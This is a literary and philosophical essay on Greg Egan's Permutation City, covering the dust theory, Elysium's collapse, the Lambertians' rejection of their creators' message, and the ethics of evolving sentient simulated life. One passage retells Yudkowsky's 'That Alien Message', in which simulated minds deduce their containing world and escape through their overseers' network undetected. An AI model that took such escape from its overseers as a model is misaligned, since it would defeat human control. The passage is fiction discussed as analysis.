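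| Weights for command, mobility and pieces | Score of first move | Score of second move |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 4, 4 | 18 | 21 |
| 10, 3, 2 | 20 | 17 |

The program chooses the second move with the first set of weights and the first move with the other set. Samuel wrote the method of adjustment, but he couldn't foresee every habit it would produce. After a day or so of practice, the program beat him fairly consistently. Samuel was no expert, and he could win again once he had studied the game a little more.

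Wiener also describes natural selection as a kind of learning that a whole species does over many generations. The comparison with Planet Lambert works well here because Deluca supplied the first organism, as Samuel supplied the program, and neither could tell what their creation would later be able to do.

The comparison breaks down because Durham and the Lambertians don't share a test of success. Wiener says that a machine can learn a game only if there is such a test and it is clear, and in checkers both players agree on what counts as winning. Durham needs the Lambertians to accept his theory, but they are looking for a theory that holds together in a dance and aren't trying to beat him. Samuel could also switch his program off, or study and play it again. Durham can't stop the Autoverse, and Elysium falls apart before he can try a second argument.

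The creator in Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" has far more power. In the story, published in *Astounding* in April 1941 (*Sturgeon, Theodore*, Encyclopedia of Science Fiction), the inventor James Kidder is impatient to see further than human science can take him, so he creates the Neoterics, tiny creatures that evolve extremely fast. He torments them so that they have to invent ways to protect themselves, according to the blog review *Microcosmic God by Theodore Sturgeon* (2013). Once they are intelligent, he gives them laws and threatens to wipe out half of them if they disobey. Karen Osborne calls him "a merciless tyrant" in *Ask the Next Question*.

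Kidder controls the Neoterics' surroundings, so they have to take him seriously whatever they think of him, and he doesn't have to persuade them. The Elysians once had at least as much power over Planet Lambert, but they used it mainly to watch. By the time Durham wants something from the Lambertians, he can't remove a single atom from their world. He couldn't threaten them even if he were willing to, and can only offer them a theory.

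## Does it make sense that the Lambertians' theory destroys Elysium?

A change of theory doesn't normally damage anything. When astronomers gave up the idea that the planets circle the Earth, the planets carried on as before. Egan needs a reason why Elysium should be different, and Durham, Zemansky and Deluca supply one in pieces in chapters 28, 30 and 32. Put together, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

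1. A world with conscious beings in it exists because its events fit together in a way that explains what those beings experience. It needs no other support.
2. A simulated world is therefore as real as the world that runs it, and neither is the fixed standard for the other.
3. The Elysians and the Lambertians explain the same planet in incompatible ways.
4. When two explanations conflict, the one that belongs to the more coherent world prevails.
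5. Planet Lambert has one set of laws throughout, while Elysium is a patchwork of environments that contradict each other.
6. So the Lambertians' explanation prevails, and whatever in Elysium depends on the other explanation gives way.

Nobody in the novel explains it this fully. Durham comes closest in chapter 28, when he tells Deluca that Elysium's environments contradict each other, and themselves, a billion times a day.

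### Equally real, but equally powerful?

Farnell finds the idea of equal reality in actual research on artificial life. The Danish physicist Steen Rasmussen held that an artificial organism's world is as real to it as ours is to us, even though its world is embedded in ours. But something can be real and still depend on something else, just as a whirlpool is as real as its river but can't outlast it.

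Zemansky's symmetry is about relative speed. When either world slows down, the other runs faster by the slowed world's clocks. The same is true of any two clocks, and it doesn't make the worlds depend on each other. A film shown at half speed lags behind the projectionist's watch, and the watch runs fast measured against the film. The film stops if the projector stops, but cutting the film doesn't affect the watch.

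Full symmetry would require each world to run the other. Suppose world A takes three ticks to compute one tick of world B, and B takes two ticks to compute one tick of A. Then it would take six ticks of A to compute one tick of A. A single world can't take six of its own ticks to advance by one, so the A that B runs would have to be a second copy, running six times slower than the original. When the original reaches tick 600, the copy has reached tick 100, and the copy inside the copy has reached tick 16.

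Such nesting is possible in principle. The recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, shows that a program can use its own complete text, so a program can simulate itself if it has unlimited memory. But the Autoverse is finite: Egan describes it as a disc a few hundred thousand kilometres thick, with a radius about one and a half times that of the outermost planet's orbit. It can't hold the endlessly growing TVC universe, so Zemansky is right to tell Deluca that Elysium hasn't become a program inside it.

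In chapter 28, Deluca objects that thousands of Copies lived in virtual environments on Earth without those environments ever changing the laws of physics outside. Durham answers by asking which is more like the real world, Elysium or the Autoverse. On Earth, a lawful world ran patchwork simulations. Elysium reverses this, because a patchwork society is simulating a lawful world, so Durham's theory is compatible with what happened on Earth.

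However, computers on Earth ran the Autoverse with the same cell rule, and Deluca's bacteria never interfered with the machines. Durham could reply that bacteria aren't conscious. In chapter 30, Deluca reflects that the Autoverse was a mere simulation when it was lifeless, and that the Lambertians changed that.

That reply doesn't explain the timing. The Lambertians have had a mathematics of infinity for thousands of years, so they must have been conscious for at least that long. Yet the Elysians were able to slow the planet down quite recently, to keep up with Lambertian science, so conscious beings and a uniform law weren't enough to stop them. The new development is the Lambertians' search for an explanation of the primordial cloud, and Durham's attempt to freeze the planet fails while that search is still going on.

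A theory that nobody has found yet would have to be damaging Elysium. Durham's Copy says in chapter 12 that physics should abandon absolute cause and effect, so perhaps a theory could affect Elysium before anyone finds it. But then Durham gains nothing by hurrying to reach the Lambertians before they find one.

### How coherent is Elysium?

In chapter 26, Deluca looks for her apartment on a map of Elysium's software. She finds it scattered among separate programs, including one for the movement of air and one for the texture of carpets. The City's high walkways can't collapse, because no program calculates the stresses in them. An Elysian could learn nothing about the TVC rules by studying a carpet.

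All of these programs nevertheless run on the TVC universe, where the same rule applies to every cell. Durham chose it for that reason. He explains in chapter 17 that a Copy in a virtual room is too much of a mess to sustain itself. His evidence is that each time he was shut down as a Copy, he woke as a flesh-and-blood man instead of staying in the virtual room. He would still be a patchwork in the TVC universe, but he expected to observe its cells, so any explanation of his experience would have to include them.

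The coherence argument is therefore Durham's own, and it threatens him seven thousand years later. By then most Elysians live in private fantasies, with the TVC rules hidden beneath many layers of software. Even the processor map that Durham's party uses in chapter 30 is largely conjecture.

Whether Planet Lambert is more coherent than Elysium depends on what coherence means.

| Test of coherence | Elysium | Planet Lambert |
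|---|---|---|
| One rule governs everything at the lowest level | Yes, the TVC rules | Yes, the cell rule |
| The inhabitants' surroundings show how that rule works | No | Yes |
| The starting state has a cause inside the world | No | Not under the cell rule, but yes under the Lambertians' equations |

Elysium fails the last test because Durham deliberately launched it from a Garden-of-Eden configuration, a state its rules could not have produced from any earlier one. He wanted proof that the world had come from somewhere else. If a world can last only when its own rules explain its existence, that choice left Elysium flawed from the start.

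The proof itself doesn't work either. In an addendum of 2009 to his question-and-answer page, Egan credits the mathematician Yair Glasner with pointing out the problem. According to a theorem by Edward Moore and John Myhill, a cellular automaton has Garden-of-Eden configurations if and only if some of its states could have come from more than one earlier state. A simple case is the rule from the nine-cell example, under which 1s spread to their neighbours:

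| Before the tick | After the tick |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 |

The upper row on the left could have grown from a single 1. The lower one is a Garden-of-Eden configuration, because this rule never produces an isolated 1. Someone who saw only the row on the right couldn't tell which history was true. Durham might face the same doubt tracing Elysium back to its launch, so its origin could have rival explanations too.

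The Lambertians object that a system following the TVC rules would last for ever. They never complain that Elysium is a patchwork; Durham's message gives them only those rules, which are perfectly uniform. In chapter 32, Deluca instead blames the idea of a creator. Egan never says whether Elysium fails because it is a patchwork, because it is endless or because its account of Planet Lambert needs a creator.

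### Why the dust theory should save both worlds

If the dust theory is true, neither world should be able to harm the other, because the dust contains the states of both. *Simulated Leibniz*, Shalizi's 1998 review, points out that the theory also makes Durham's launch unnecessary, because the universe he wants to start exists whatever he does. Shalizi thinks the storytelling is strong enough to keep readers engaged despite this problem. When asked why believers in the theory should pursue any goal, Egan answers that some would become passive and others wouldn't, and that he chose the more interesting story.

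Shalizi's point that launching Elysium can't bring it into existence also implies that dissolving it can't remove it. Somewhere in the dust, the Elysians' seven-thousand-year history would continue without the collapse. Egan accepts that the ending contradicts what he calls the "pure" theory, in which every arrangement that contains observers persists. He adds that the theory could arguably permit any set of experiences, including the collapse, but that this isn't what he meant.

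The dust theory may also make patterns too easy to find. If we can choose which event comes next, two events, labelled 0 and 1, are enough to spell out any life. We pick 0, then 1, then 1 again, and so on. But then the list of picks contains all the information about that life, and the events contribute almost nothing. If something has to supply the list, a mind still needs something like a computer, and Elysium would have ended when Durham deleted it on Earth.

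Some readers have told Egan that a series of states can be conscious only if each state causes the next. He replies that, according to the dust theory, causality is only correlation between states. His reply is consistent, but it doesn't show that a correlation somebody could pick out afterwards is enough for a mind.

Chapter 16 suggests a way to reconcile part of the ending with the theory. Durham, who has believed he is a Copy, learns that he is a flesh-and-blood man visiting a virtual room. He reasons that the visitor and the Copy had the same thoughts and perceptions. As long as neither could tell which he was, they were one person, and that person now has two pasts. If the Copy had kept running after the visitor learned the truth, they would have become two people again.

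The Lambertians might have two pasts in the same way. Their experience could belong both to Deluca's Autoverse and to a universe that follows their field equations, as long as nothing they know distinguishes the two. Once they adopt the equations, they would belong only to the second universe, and the Elysians would lose them. Deluca comes close to this idea in chapter 28, when she thinks that her choices decided only which biosphere appeared on her screen, and that the Lambertians would have assembled themselves from the dust without her.

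On this reading, the two worlds separate without conflict. But the Elysians should still have their own Autoverse, running on working processors, and the reading doesn't explain why those processors stop responding.

### Was Elysium destroyed?

The City melts only when seen from Deluca's side. For Peer and Kate, who are inside it in chapter 31, the City stays still, and they notice only that every Elysian has disappeared within seconds. Three well-dressed puppets stroll along a walkway and pass through Kate, still smiling and talking.

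Kate decides that the Elysians discovered the stowaways, made themselves a clean copy of the City, and abandoned the stowaways as a punishment. Peer suggests that an astonishing new artwork has drawn everyone away, or that a link has broken. Peer is right about the link, since the software map in chapter 30 shows the City without its data link to the hub. The other guesses are wrong but sensible, because nothing Kate and Peer can see suggests that the Lambertians and their new theory of matter are involved.

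Deluca's evidence that the other regions were destroyed is hardly better than theirs, since it consists only of the dark patch of unresponsive processors on her map. The same patch covers the Autoverse, and nothing suggests that the Lambertians have been harmed. An unresponsive region may have been destroyed, or it may still be running independently.

"Separated" is therefore a better word than "destroyed" for the City and the Autoverse, and probably for Thomas Riemann's world as well. But Elysium certainly ends as one society on one endless grid. Peer and Kate are no longer immortal and have the kind of finite existence that the Lambertians could accept.

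The survival of the City and Riemann's world is hard to reconcile with Durham's argument. The City is indestructible scenery, and Riemann's world is even stranger. In chapter 25, books he has torn to shreds return to their shelves, and his wounds heal without a trace. In chapter 29, his garden dissolves into patches of light until he touches an old scar. If uniform laws decided which worlds last, these two should have collapsed first.

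Deluca suspects that Riemann's world can do without the rest of Elysium, and Riemann has apparently cut himself off. The City can do without the rest too, and its software closes up into a self-contained ball as she watches. Self-sufficiency fits these two cases better than coherence does. But Elysium was also self-sufficient, since it had run for seven thousand years without help from Earth.

Chapter 29, Riemann's last, offers another clue. For most of his life, he has been haunted by the night in Hamburg when he killed a woman named Anna. Now he relives that night, and this time he calls an ambulance. His world breaks away soon afterwards. Like the Lambertians, he has replaced the true account of his past with one he can live with, but Egan doesn't connect the two events.

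### Why our world looks too orderly

Egan says on the same page that the ending came from a dissatisfaction with the dust theory that he has never managed to make precise. The universe is more orderly than the theory requires. Conscious beings need enough regularity to go on thinking and remembering, but they don't need distant stars to obey the same laws as a falling cup. He argues that if every arrangement of the dust that contained observers were real, chaotic surroundings would be billions of times more common than lawful ones.

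A small example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose a piece of the dust is a row of 40 cells, each holding 0 or 1. An observer's thoughts take up ten cells, which must hold one particular pattern, and the other thirty are the observer's surroundings. Those thirty can be filled in 2<sup>30</sup> ways, or about 1.07 billion. Even if a thousand of these looked lawful, the observer would have about a one-in-a-million chance of living in a lawful world. The chance shrinks with every further moment that must be lawful.

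We live in a lawful world, so the pure dust theory is probably false. Smith (2000) made the same argument in *Re: Permutation City*, a mailing list message, seven years before Egan's page appeared. Smith calls the argument a disproof but concludes only that the theory is unlikely.

The characters come close to this problem in chapter 12. The Durham outside asks where the leftover letters are if the universe is an anagram of random events. His Copy replies that they are at the quantum level, where events are random, and that everything larger is in order. This shows where some disorder might be, but not why so little of it appears elsewhere.

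The weak point of the counting argument is the word "most", which has a clear meaning for 1.07 billion rows but not for an infinite collection. If we count in the usual order, one whole number in ten is a multiple of ten. But if we list the same numbers as 10, 1, 20, 2, 30, 3 and so on, half of the entries are multiples of ten, and the list never runs out of either kind. The dust has no position or order of its own, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one list to another.

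A defender of the theory could use this freedom to give simple, lawful worlds more weight, so that the order we see would no longer be surprising. But that weighting would be an extra law of nature, which the dust theory was supposed to make unnecessary. Egan thinks something like it must be missing, and he wrote the struggle between the two worlds to suggest a deeper principle that the Elysians don't yet understand. Deluca makes the same point in chapter 32, when she says that deeper rules must determine which explanations hold and which dissolve.

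### Does the ending rule out a creator?

Deluca also concludes, much more broadly, that a universe with conscious beings either "makes sense of itself on its own terms, as a self-contained whole", or doesn't make sense at all, and that there can never be any gods.

In the 1998 interview *The Way Things Are*, Carlos Pavón suggests to Egan that the novel's cosmology makes God logically impossible. Egan neither accepts nor rejects this. He says that "God" isn't really an answer to the question of why anything exists, and that it is better to be patient and keep working. He later explains that in this cosmology, a universe without life is meaningless, and physical laws exist only so far as they create or explain observers. Here Egan himself states the first premise of the coherence argument. Farnell adds that the ending keeps this dependence on observers but removes humans from the center.

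Deluca's conclusion doesn't follow from the Lambertians' success. They have explained the cloud without a creator, but she chose its composition herself in 2051. A good theory without a creator shows that the inhabitants don't need one to explain their world, but the world may still have had one.

The dust theory could close that gap. Durham's Copy insists in chapter 12 that there is no real difference between finding a world and creating it. If so, Deluca only found the Lambertians, and nobody has ever created anything. But Elysium should have survived under this pure form of the theory, so Deluca can't use it to conclude that there are no creators while Elysium is collapsing around her. She also doesn't act on that conclusion, since she immediately prepares to launch another universe from the same kind of unexplained beginning.

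### Argument and dramatic licence

The argument from order is the strongest reasoning behind the ending, but it supports much less than the ending shows. Anyone who accepts the dust theory needs a further principle to explain why the world is lawful. That principle need not depend on what the inhabitants believe, or allow a simulation to override the world that runs it. It is simpler to reject the dust theory, although Egan has yet to hear a convincing refutation of it on purely logical grounds.

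The way Elysium collapses serves the plot rather than following from the novel's premise. The damage spreads outwards from the Autoverse, but a contradiction between two explanations has no location. A principle that favoured lawful worlds should also have ruled out Elysium at its launch, when it was already a patchwork. Instead, the collapse comes seven thousand years later, and the Elysians have six hours to escape.

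## Should the Lambertians have believed their creators?

Most of what Durham's party told the Lambertians was true. The Lambertians' world did begin as a cellular automaton, and somebody outside it did choose the contents of the primordial cloud. But the Lambertians still had good reasons to reject the message. A claim can be true when nobody has enough evidence to believe it, just as a jury can be right to acquit a guilty man for lack of evidence.

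Some people's word deserves extra weight because of what they have seen or know, and Durham assumes that his does. In chapter 30, he insists that the Lambertians have to face the truth about who made them. Deluca asks whether this isn't like saying that the original Durham was only a lunatic with strange delusions, and that any better explanation he found for his life had to be wrong. Durham is silent for a while, then replies that Elysium is at stake, which explains why he wants the Lambertians to believe him but gives them no reason to.

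### The Town Meeting

The Elysians had already debated whether to tell the Lambertians anything. In chapter 24, Egan describes a Town Meeting of about eight thousand Elysians. The rule in force, dated January 5, 3052, forbids contact until the Lambertians have built computers and run simulations of life as sophisticated as the Autoverse.

Repetto asks the meeting to overturn it. He thinks the test is misconceived, because the Lambertians are born able to think in numerical models and don't need machines to understand what a model is. They want to know where they came from and can't find the answer inside the Autoverse, so he thinks the Elysians have a responsibility to tell them. He could have added that waiting does harm. Individual Lambertians die, many of them young, and each generation that studies the cloud without being told is working on a question it can't answer. If a team finds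 a convincing false theory in the meantime, the Elysians will have to argue against it when they do tell the truth.

Elaine Sanderson, a former US attorney general, replies that the Elysians should be honest without arriving as gods. She wants to wait until the Lambertians have thought of creators for themselves, explored the idea fully and decided what such beings would mean to them. She argues that if aliens had visited Earth when people first looked up at the sky in confusion, they would have become gods. By the early twenty-first century, people had been discussing contact for decades and could have met aliens as equals. Sanderson would make contact when the Lambertians find their creators' absence harder to explain than their arrival, because she says it would be dishonest to stay hidden after that.

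Sanderson is defending what could be called epistemic independence, the ability to reach and judge beliefs by one's own evidence and standards, without relying on a creator's word. An independent thinker can still learn from a stranger, as long as she has some way to check what the stranger says. If the Lambertians first heard of creators from a creator, they would have only that creator's version of the idea, whereas a century of arguing about it beforehand would have taught them what questions to ask.

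Another 307 Elysians speak, 162 for Repetto, 140 for Sanderson and five for neither. Sanderson wins the vote by ten per cent, or roughly 4,400 to 3,600 if everyone present took part. The decision covers only the shared Autoverse, since any founder who disagrees can copy the whole planet into private territory and do as they please there. Durham takes the defeat badly and tries to hide it. If he already knew he couldn't freeze the Autoverse, he kept that from the meeting, and the others voted without knowing that their lives might depend on the Lambertians' beliefs.

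Sanderson asks how many more centuries the Lambertians can need to guess the truth, and seems to assume that they will guess it eventually. She has no plan for what to do if a false theory satisfies them so well that they stop looking.

### Could they have worked it out alone?

David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) gives reasons to doubt that the Lambertians would have guessed they had creators. One character, Cleanthes, argues that the world resembles a machine and so must have had an intelligent maker. Another, Philo, answers that we infer a builder from a house because we have seen people build houses, but nobody has seen anyone make a universe. The Lambertians have less basis for Cleanthes's argument than he does, because they have no houses, tools or machines and so have never seen a designed object to compare the world with.

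Philo adds that even if the argument worked, we would learn very little about the maker from it. Many gods might have cooperated, after botching many earlier worlds, or ours might be the "first rude essay of some infant deity". Hume meant this as mockery, but it fairly describes the origins of Planet Lambert. One man invented the physics while trying to answer another question, a second paid for the planet, and a programmer who was short of money designed it after an earlier version turned out to be a desert.

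Philo also asks why we should stop at a designer. If an orderly world needs a maker, the maker's orderly mind seems to need one too, so we might as well stop at the world. The Lambertians raise the same problem within minutes of hearing Durham's theory, when they ask about the universe in which their own was made.

The rule of 3052 looks better than Repetto allows. Lambertians who had built their own Autoverse would have seen worlds made, so Philo's main objection would no longer apply to them. But they might never build one, because they get on so well without technology.

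They would also have been able to follow the simulation argument, which Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Suppose that a fraction *a* of civilisations like ours go on to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, and that each of these runs *n* such histories on average. If simulated and unsimulated histories contain similar numbers of people, the fraction of all such people who are simulated is:

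f = an / (an + 1)

If one civilisation in a thousand runs 10,000 histories, then *an* is 10 and about 91 per cent of these people are simulated. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of the survivors choose to, or we almost certainly live in one. He doesn't conclude that we are probably simulated.

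The Lambertians can't use this argument yet. It assumes that a computer can support a conscious mind, and they have never imagined a computer. It also concerns simulations of the simulators' own ancestors, which the Lambertians are not. Even a Lambertian who accepted the conclusion would not learn who was running the simulation, or whether four robots in a meadow spoke for them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines simulated people who do discover the outside world. Their average IQ is 140 on our scale. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one star every second, each by a factor of exactly 256. After about seven weeks, the changes form a 32 × 512 × 256 grid of binary digits. After years of work, the people have two leading theories. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular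 automaton. A second grid arrives ten years after the first. It fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. Over the following ages, the people work out the physics of the outside world and conclude that they are living in a simulation on one of its computers. They then escape through the senders' network before the senders suspect anything.

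The moral of Yudkowsky's story is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his evidence. But Yudkowsky accepts that evidence can't help anyone learn a fact it has no connection with, and this limit matters a great deal on Planet Lambert. The people in his story keep receiving new pictures of the outside, while the Lambertians have only the composition of the cloud, which is thirty-one independent proportions. If they could measure each to about one part in a thousand, they would have some 310 bits, and they won't receive any more.

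Those digits do carry a trace of Deluca, who picked a cloud that would produce a habitable planet. But inhabitants of a planet that formed by chance from such a cloud would see the same thing, and the clouds that failed to produce a habitable planet would have no inhabitants to observe anything different. The cells contain a better clue. They hold numbers from 0 to 255, or 2<sup>8</sup> possible values, a natural range for someone with a binary computer. The Lambertians would have to discover the cells and then invent the computer before they could notice this.

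### What could the visitors prove?

Since the Lambertians hadn't guessed, Durham had to persuade them, and he could no longer change anything in their world directly. Hume's essay on miracles, published in 1748, offers a test for such cases. We should believe a report of something extraordinary only if it would be even more extraordinary for the report to be false. In modern terms, evidence supports a claim to the extent that it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false:

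odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance if false)

Suppose a Lambertian starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the visitors made its world rather than being ordinary travellers from elsewhere in it. The chances below are invented, but they show why the ship was such poor evidence.

| What the visitors do | Chance if they are creators | Chance if they are travellers | Odds afterwards |
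|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive in a ship | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Describe a dance on the far side of the planet before any messenger could | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1,000 |
| Forecast distant weather exactly | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 9 to 1 |
| Make an atom appear in mid-air | 0.9 | 0.00001 | 90 to 1 |

Durham had already tried the atom and failed. He could still have performed the two feats in the middle, because the viewing software worked until the collapse. Repetto uses it to find the team of scientists from three kilometres away. An exact forecast may also have been possible. Peer tells Kate in chapter 24 that the Autoverse is deterministic, so every Lambertian in a copy would beat its wings exactly as in the original, up to the moment of contact. The Elysians might have run a copy ahead of the original and told the Lambertians what would happen. But this would have meant creating a second population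 of conscious Lambertians just to make a prediction, and Repetto won't even simulate one whole Lambertian brain.

Even a miracle would have proved only that the visitors had power over the planet, not that they had created it. Durham got in through a neighbouring pyramid. Before the rules failed, anyone who got in the same way could have moved an atom without having created anything. Two of the four visitors, Repetto and Zemansky, belong to later generations and had no part in designing the planet.

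Deluca had raised this difficulty in chapter 23, when Durham woke her and she refused to believe she was in Elysium. He ran one of her programs, which should have taken years on any real computer, and it finished at once. She replied that he could have frozen them both while it ran or worked out the answers in advance. When he invited her to change the equations, she pointed out that he could fake the new results too. Nothing he did could convince her, because he controlled everything she could see. In the meadow, his problem is instead that he controls almost nothing.

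Deluca finally believed Durham when he showed her the life on Planet Lambert, which was too elaborate for anyone to have faked. This suggests a better way to approach the Lambertians, which is to offer them evidence that only their makers would have. Deluca could have described the genes of *A. hydrophila*, a few of whose biochemical mechanisms survive in living species, and the Lambertians could have compared her description with whatever they later learned about their own genes. The visitors could have drawn thousands more such predictions from Elysium's record of mutations, but that would probably have taken decades, and Durham was in a hurry.

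The Lambertians didn't need to trust Durham to test one part of his message. Anyone who knows the cell rule can try to work out whether it produces thirty-two kinds of atom with the right properties. But his claim that somebody chose the amounts in the cloud would fit any amounts, so they had only his word for the answer to the question that troubled them most.

### A witness with something to gain

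Durham was less credible than he might have been, largely through his own doing. He admits to Deluca in chapter 28 that he chose the Autoverse partly because its physics can't explain the elements. He thought this would leave any intelligent life there to make sense of itself "on our terms". Deluca had guessed only at practical reasons, such as the lighter computation.

The missing explanation for the cloud is not a lie, because the cloud really did have a designer, and a Lambertian who inferred one from the gap would have been right. But Durham picked a world in which the inhabitants' evidence would run out at the point where he wanted them to need him. He therefore can't treat the lack of another explanation as a point in favour of his own, even if his is accurate.

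The message also dated the creation two billion years too early. Deluca considers this a white lie, to be corrected once the Lambertians have accepted the basic idea.

Durham's party understandably preferred this version, which was easier to believe than the truth. In the true version, the Lambertians' excellent theory of how the planets formed describes events that never happened. The English naturalist Philip Gosse made a similar claim about the Earth in *Omphalos* (1857), arguing that God had created the world with the marks of a past it had never had. Most of his readers disliked the idea because no rock or fossil could ever count against it, and the true story of the Lambertians' world was unattractive for the same reason.

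The date was a bad thing to lie about, because it was one of the few details the Lambertians might eventually have checked for themselves. If they had found no trace of the first two billion years, they would have had good reason to doubt everything else the visitors had told them. The lie also broke the promise of honesty that had won Sanderson the vote. She had praised the Elysians for giving up their old plan to pose as explorers from another star, and said there would be no lying to the Lambertians.

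Durham hopes to benefit from a second false impression. While Mouthpiece dances, he remarks that its theory may seem more credible because the swarm plainly doesn't come from a nearby community. A theory that had really come from far away would have survived the judgement of many teams, but Durham's had survived none, and every version Repetto tried in advance had failed.

Durham doubts some of his own testimony. He wants the Lambertians to believe in the TVC rules because he is no longer sure that the rules hold.

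A motive like this weakens testimony even when the testimony is true. Durham would have been just as eager to persuade the Lambertians if his account of their origin had been mistaken, so his eagerness is no evidence that the account is right. The Lambertians don't know about his motive, so they can't be discounting his account because of it. But a reader who blames them for ignoring their creators should take it into account.

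### Is an endless universe absurd?

The Lambertians objected that a system following the TVC rules would last for ever. Experience gave them some support, since none of their own models had an infinite result. Human physicists are suspicious of infinities too. Classical physics implied that the radiation inside a hot oven should contain infinite energy. In 1900, Max Planck published a formula that avoided this result and led to quantum theory.

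But an oven with infinite energy conflicts with what anyone can measure, and a universe without an end doesn't conflict with any measurement. However long the Lambertians watched it, they would see only a finite part of its history. The TVC universe is also finite at every moment. It resembles the row of cells from the start of this account, in which a single 1 spreads to its neighbours. On a row with no edges, the number of 1s after *t* ticks is:

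2t + 1

After three ticks there are seven, and after a million ticks there are 2,000,001. The count keeps growing but is always finite. Philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished a process that can always continue from a completed infinite quantity, and many accept such a process while rejecting completed infinities.

The objection would also require the Lambertians to reject the theory of gravity they accept, because it too describes an endless process. In that theory, a lone planet orbits its sun forever unless something disturbs it. Perhaps they regard the theory as a way to calculate where a planet will be on a given day, and ignore what it implies about eternity. They could have treated the TVC rules the same way.

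Their objection also does not fully support their conclusion. Durham had claimed that their world follows a cell rule, that someone created it, and that its creators live in an endless grid. If an endless grid is impossible, the third claim is false, but the other two may still be true. The Autoverse had once run on ordinary, finite computers on Earth. The Lambertians could have asked for a different account of the outer universe instead of rejecting everything. But all three claims came from one source, and it is reasonable to trust a witness less after hearing something that sounds absurd.

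So the Lambertians were right not to accept the message, but the reason they gave was closer to a prejudice than a proof. They also decided quickly. One team considered Durham's theory for a few minutes and didn't test whether it could predict anything. The scientists in *That Alien Message* keep considering the automaton theory for ten years, although nobody can get it to work. They give bright students the first 32 rows of a grid and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

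A human scientist in the Lambertians' place might have put the chance of a creator at one in a thousand and watched for further evidence. The Lambertians would find this hard, because a dance can't mark its theory as unlikely but worth remembering.

Events then partly supported the Lambertians. Elysium began to fall apart while Durham was still complaining about their mathematics, and in chapter 32 Deluca wonders whether they were right and infinity is meaningless. But the decay of one grid doesn't show that an endless one is impossible, and the Lambertians' disbelief may have helped to cause the decay.

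### What is a creator's word worth?

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers asks whether someone running a simulation would be a god to those inside it. Such a person would have created the simulated world, and might have great power over it and knowledge of it, but needn't be good or wise. Chalmers sees no reason to worship anyone just for having made a universe. Durham's party would be weak gods by this measure, because although two of its members helped to create the planet, none of them can move an atom there, and they have come to save their own world.

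Chalmers also argues that people who learned they were in a simulation could keep most of their beliefs. Their tables and trees would still exist, though they would consist of bits at the lowest level. Likewise, if the Lambertians accepted the cell rule, they could keep their thirty-two atoms and their theories of gravity and natural selection, and add a layer underneath. Believing the message would have meant giving up less than Sanderson feared when she spoke of swallowing their vision of the universe whole.

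Creators have authority as witnesses, but only on what they have witnessed. Deluca remembers choosing the cloud, and Lambertian science could not replace her memory of it. But nobody has seen the TVC universe last for ever. Durham predicted that it would, based on rules he had tested and then begun to doubt. The Lambertians rejected his message on this point, where he knew least and they had no reason to prefer his judgement to theirs.

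Stanisław Lem goes further in "Non Serviam", which *Personetics* (2005), a blog post about the story, dates to 1971. Lem wrote it as a review of an imaginary book by a Professor Dobb, who creates minds called personoids inside a computer and listens to their debates without their knowing he exists. One of them, ADAN, considers what they would owe a creator if they had one. *Poetry, Philosophy, or Science?*, an online forum thread, quotes his main argument that "when there is no full certainty, there is no full accountability". A god who leaves his existence in doubt can't fairly demand that anyone act as if it were certain. ADAN will allow people to suppose that life continues after death, provided that this doesn't change how they live now. If it does, they may be sacrificing what certainly exists for someone who perhaps doesn't. He concludes that creatures owe God nothing, neither love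 nor hate nor gratitude.

The Dutch literary journal De Revisor quotes a companion argument from the story, that a perfectly just God has no right to punish people for failing to believe in him. If he punishes them anyway, he isn't perfectly just, and the description of him contradicts itself. Anything follows from a contradiction, so believers could no longer draw any reliable conclusion about what he wants.

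ADAN's main target is Pascal's wager, the argument that we should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. If *p* is the chance that God exists, then however small it is:

p × ∞ = ∞

The infinite reward therefore seems to outweigh anything finite that a believer gives up. The wager wouldn't tempt a Lambertian, who would reject the idea of an infinite reward before considering whether God exists. Pascal's unbeliever also risks losing his own eternal life, whereas in Egan's novel the creators risk losing theirs if the Lambertians don't believe in them.

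ADAN claims that pure logic supports his principle, but the principle is too strong. We hold a driver responsible for reversing over a bicycle even if she wasn't certain it was there, because she should have looked. People can have duties under uncertainty, including a duty to find out more. This weaker principle still favours the Lambertians. They learned the visitors' dance, noticed that the theory was incomplete, asked for the missing part and explained what they thought was wrong with it. Nobody told them that lives might depend on their answer, so they had no reason to take more than ordinary care.

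The Lambertians also owed the Elysians no special deference. Farnell quotes the critic Nigel Clark, who writes that artificial life has "no obligation to perform for the gaze of an outside observer". The Elysians had been such observers for three billion Lambertian years. Durham expected the Lambertians to confirm, at first contact, a theory that the Elysians needed. After they refused, he began to treat them as critics whose objections he would have to answer.

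## What do creators owe to beings that evolve in a simulation?

Egan came to think that nobody should run a world like Planet Lambert. On a question-and-answer page he posted in 2007, thirteen years after the novel, he writes that his greatest regret about the book is that he let intelligent life evolve in the Autoverse without asking whether that was right. Anyone who really did this "would have to be utterly morally bankrupt", he writes, because billions of sentient creatures would live, struggle and die as life evolved from micro-organisms to intelligence.

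His argument has four steps:

1. Evolution can't get from microbes to intelligent beings without producing vast numbers of creatures that can feel.
2. Many of those creatures will starve, fall ill or be eaten, and they will suffer.
3. Our own ancestors suffered in the same way, but that gives nobody the right to inflict such suffering on others.
4. So it is gravely wrong to evolve intelligent life on purpose.

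Egan applies this to real AI research too. He calls it "an abomination" to evolve programs that can feel, discarding millions of them along the way, and he thinks an AI produced like that would be entitled to despise its makers. He doesn't object to evolving narrow software for routine jobs.

"Billions" may be far too low. The Lambertians already looked much as they do now several hundred thousand years before the Town Meeting. Suppose that ten million of them were alive at any time over 300,000 years, and that each lived for ten years. These figures are invented, but they give:

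10<sup>7</sup> × 300,000 ÷ 10 = 3 × 10<sup>11</sup>

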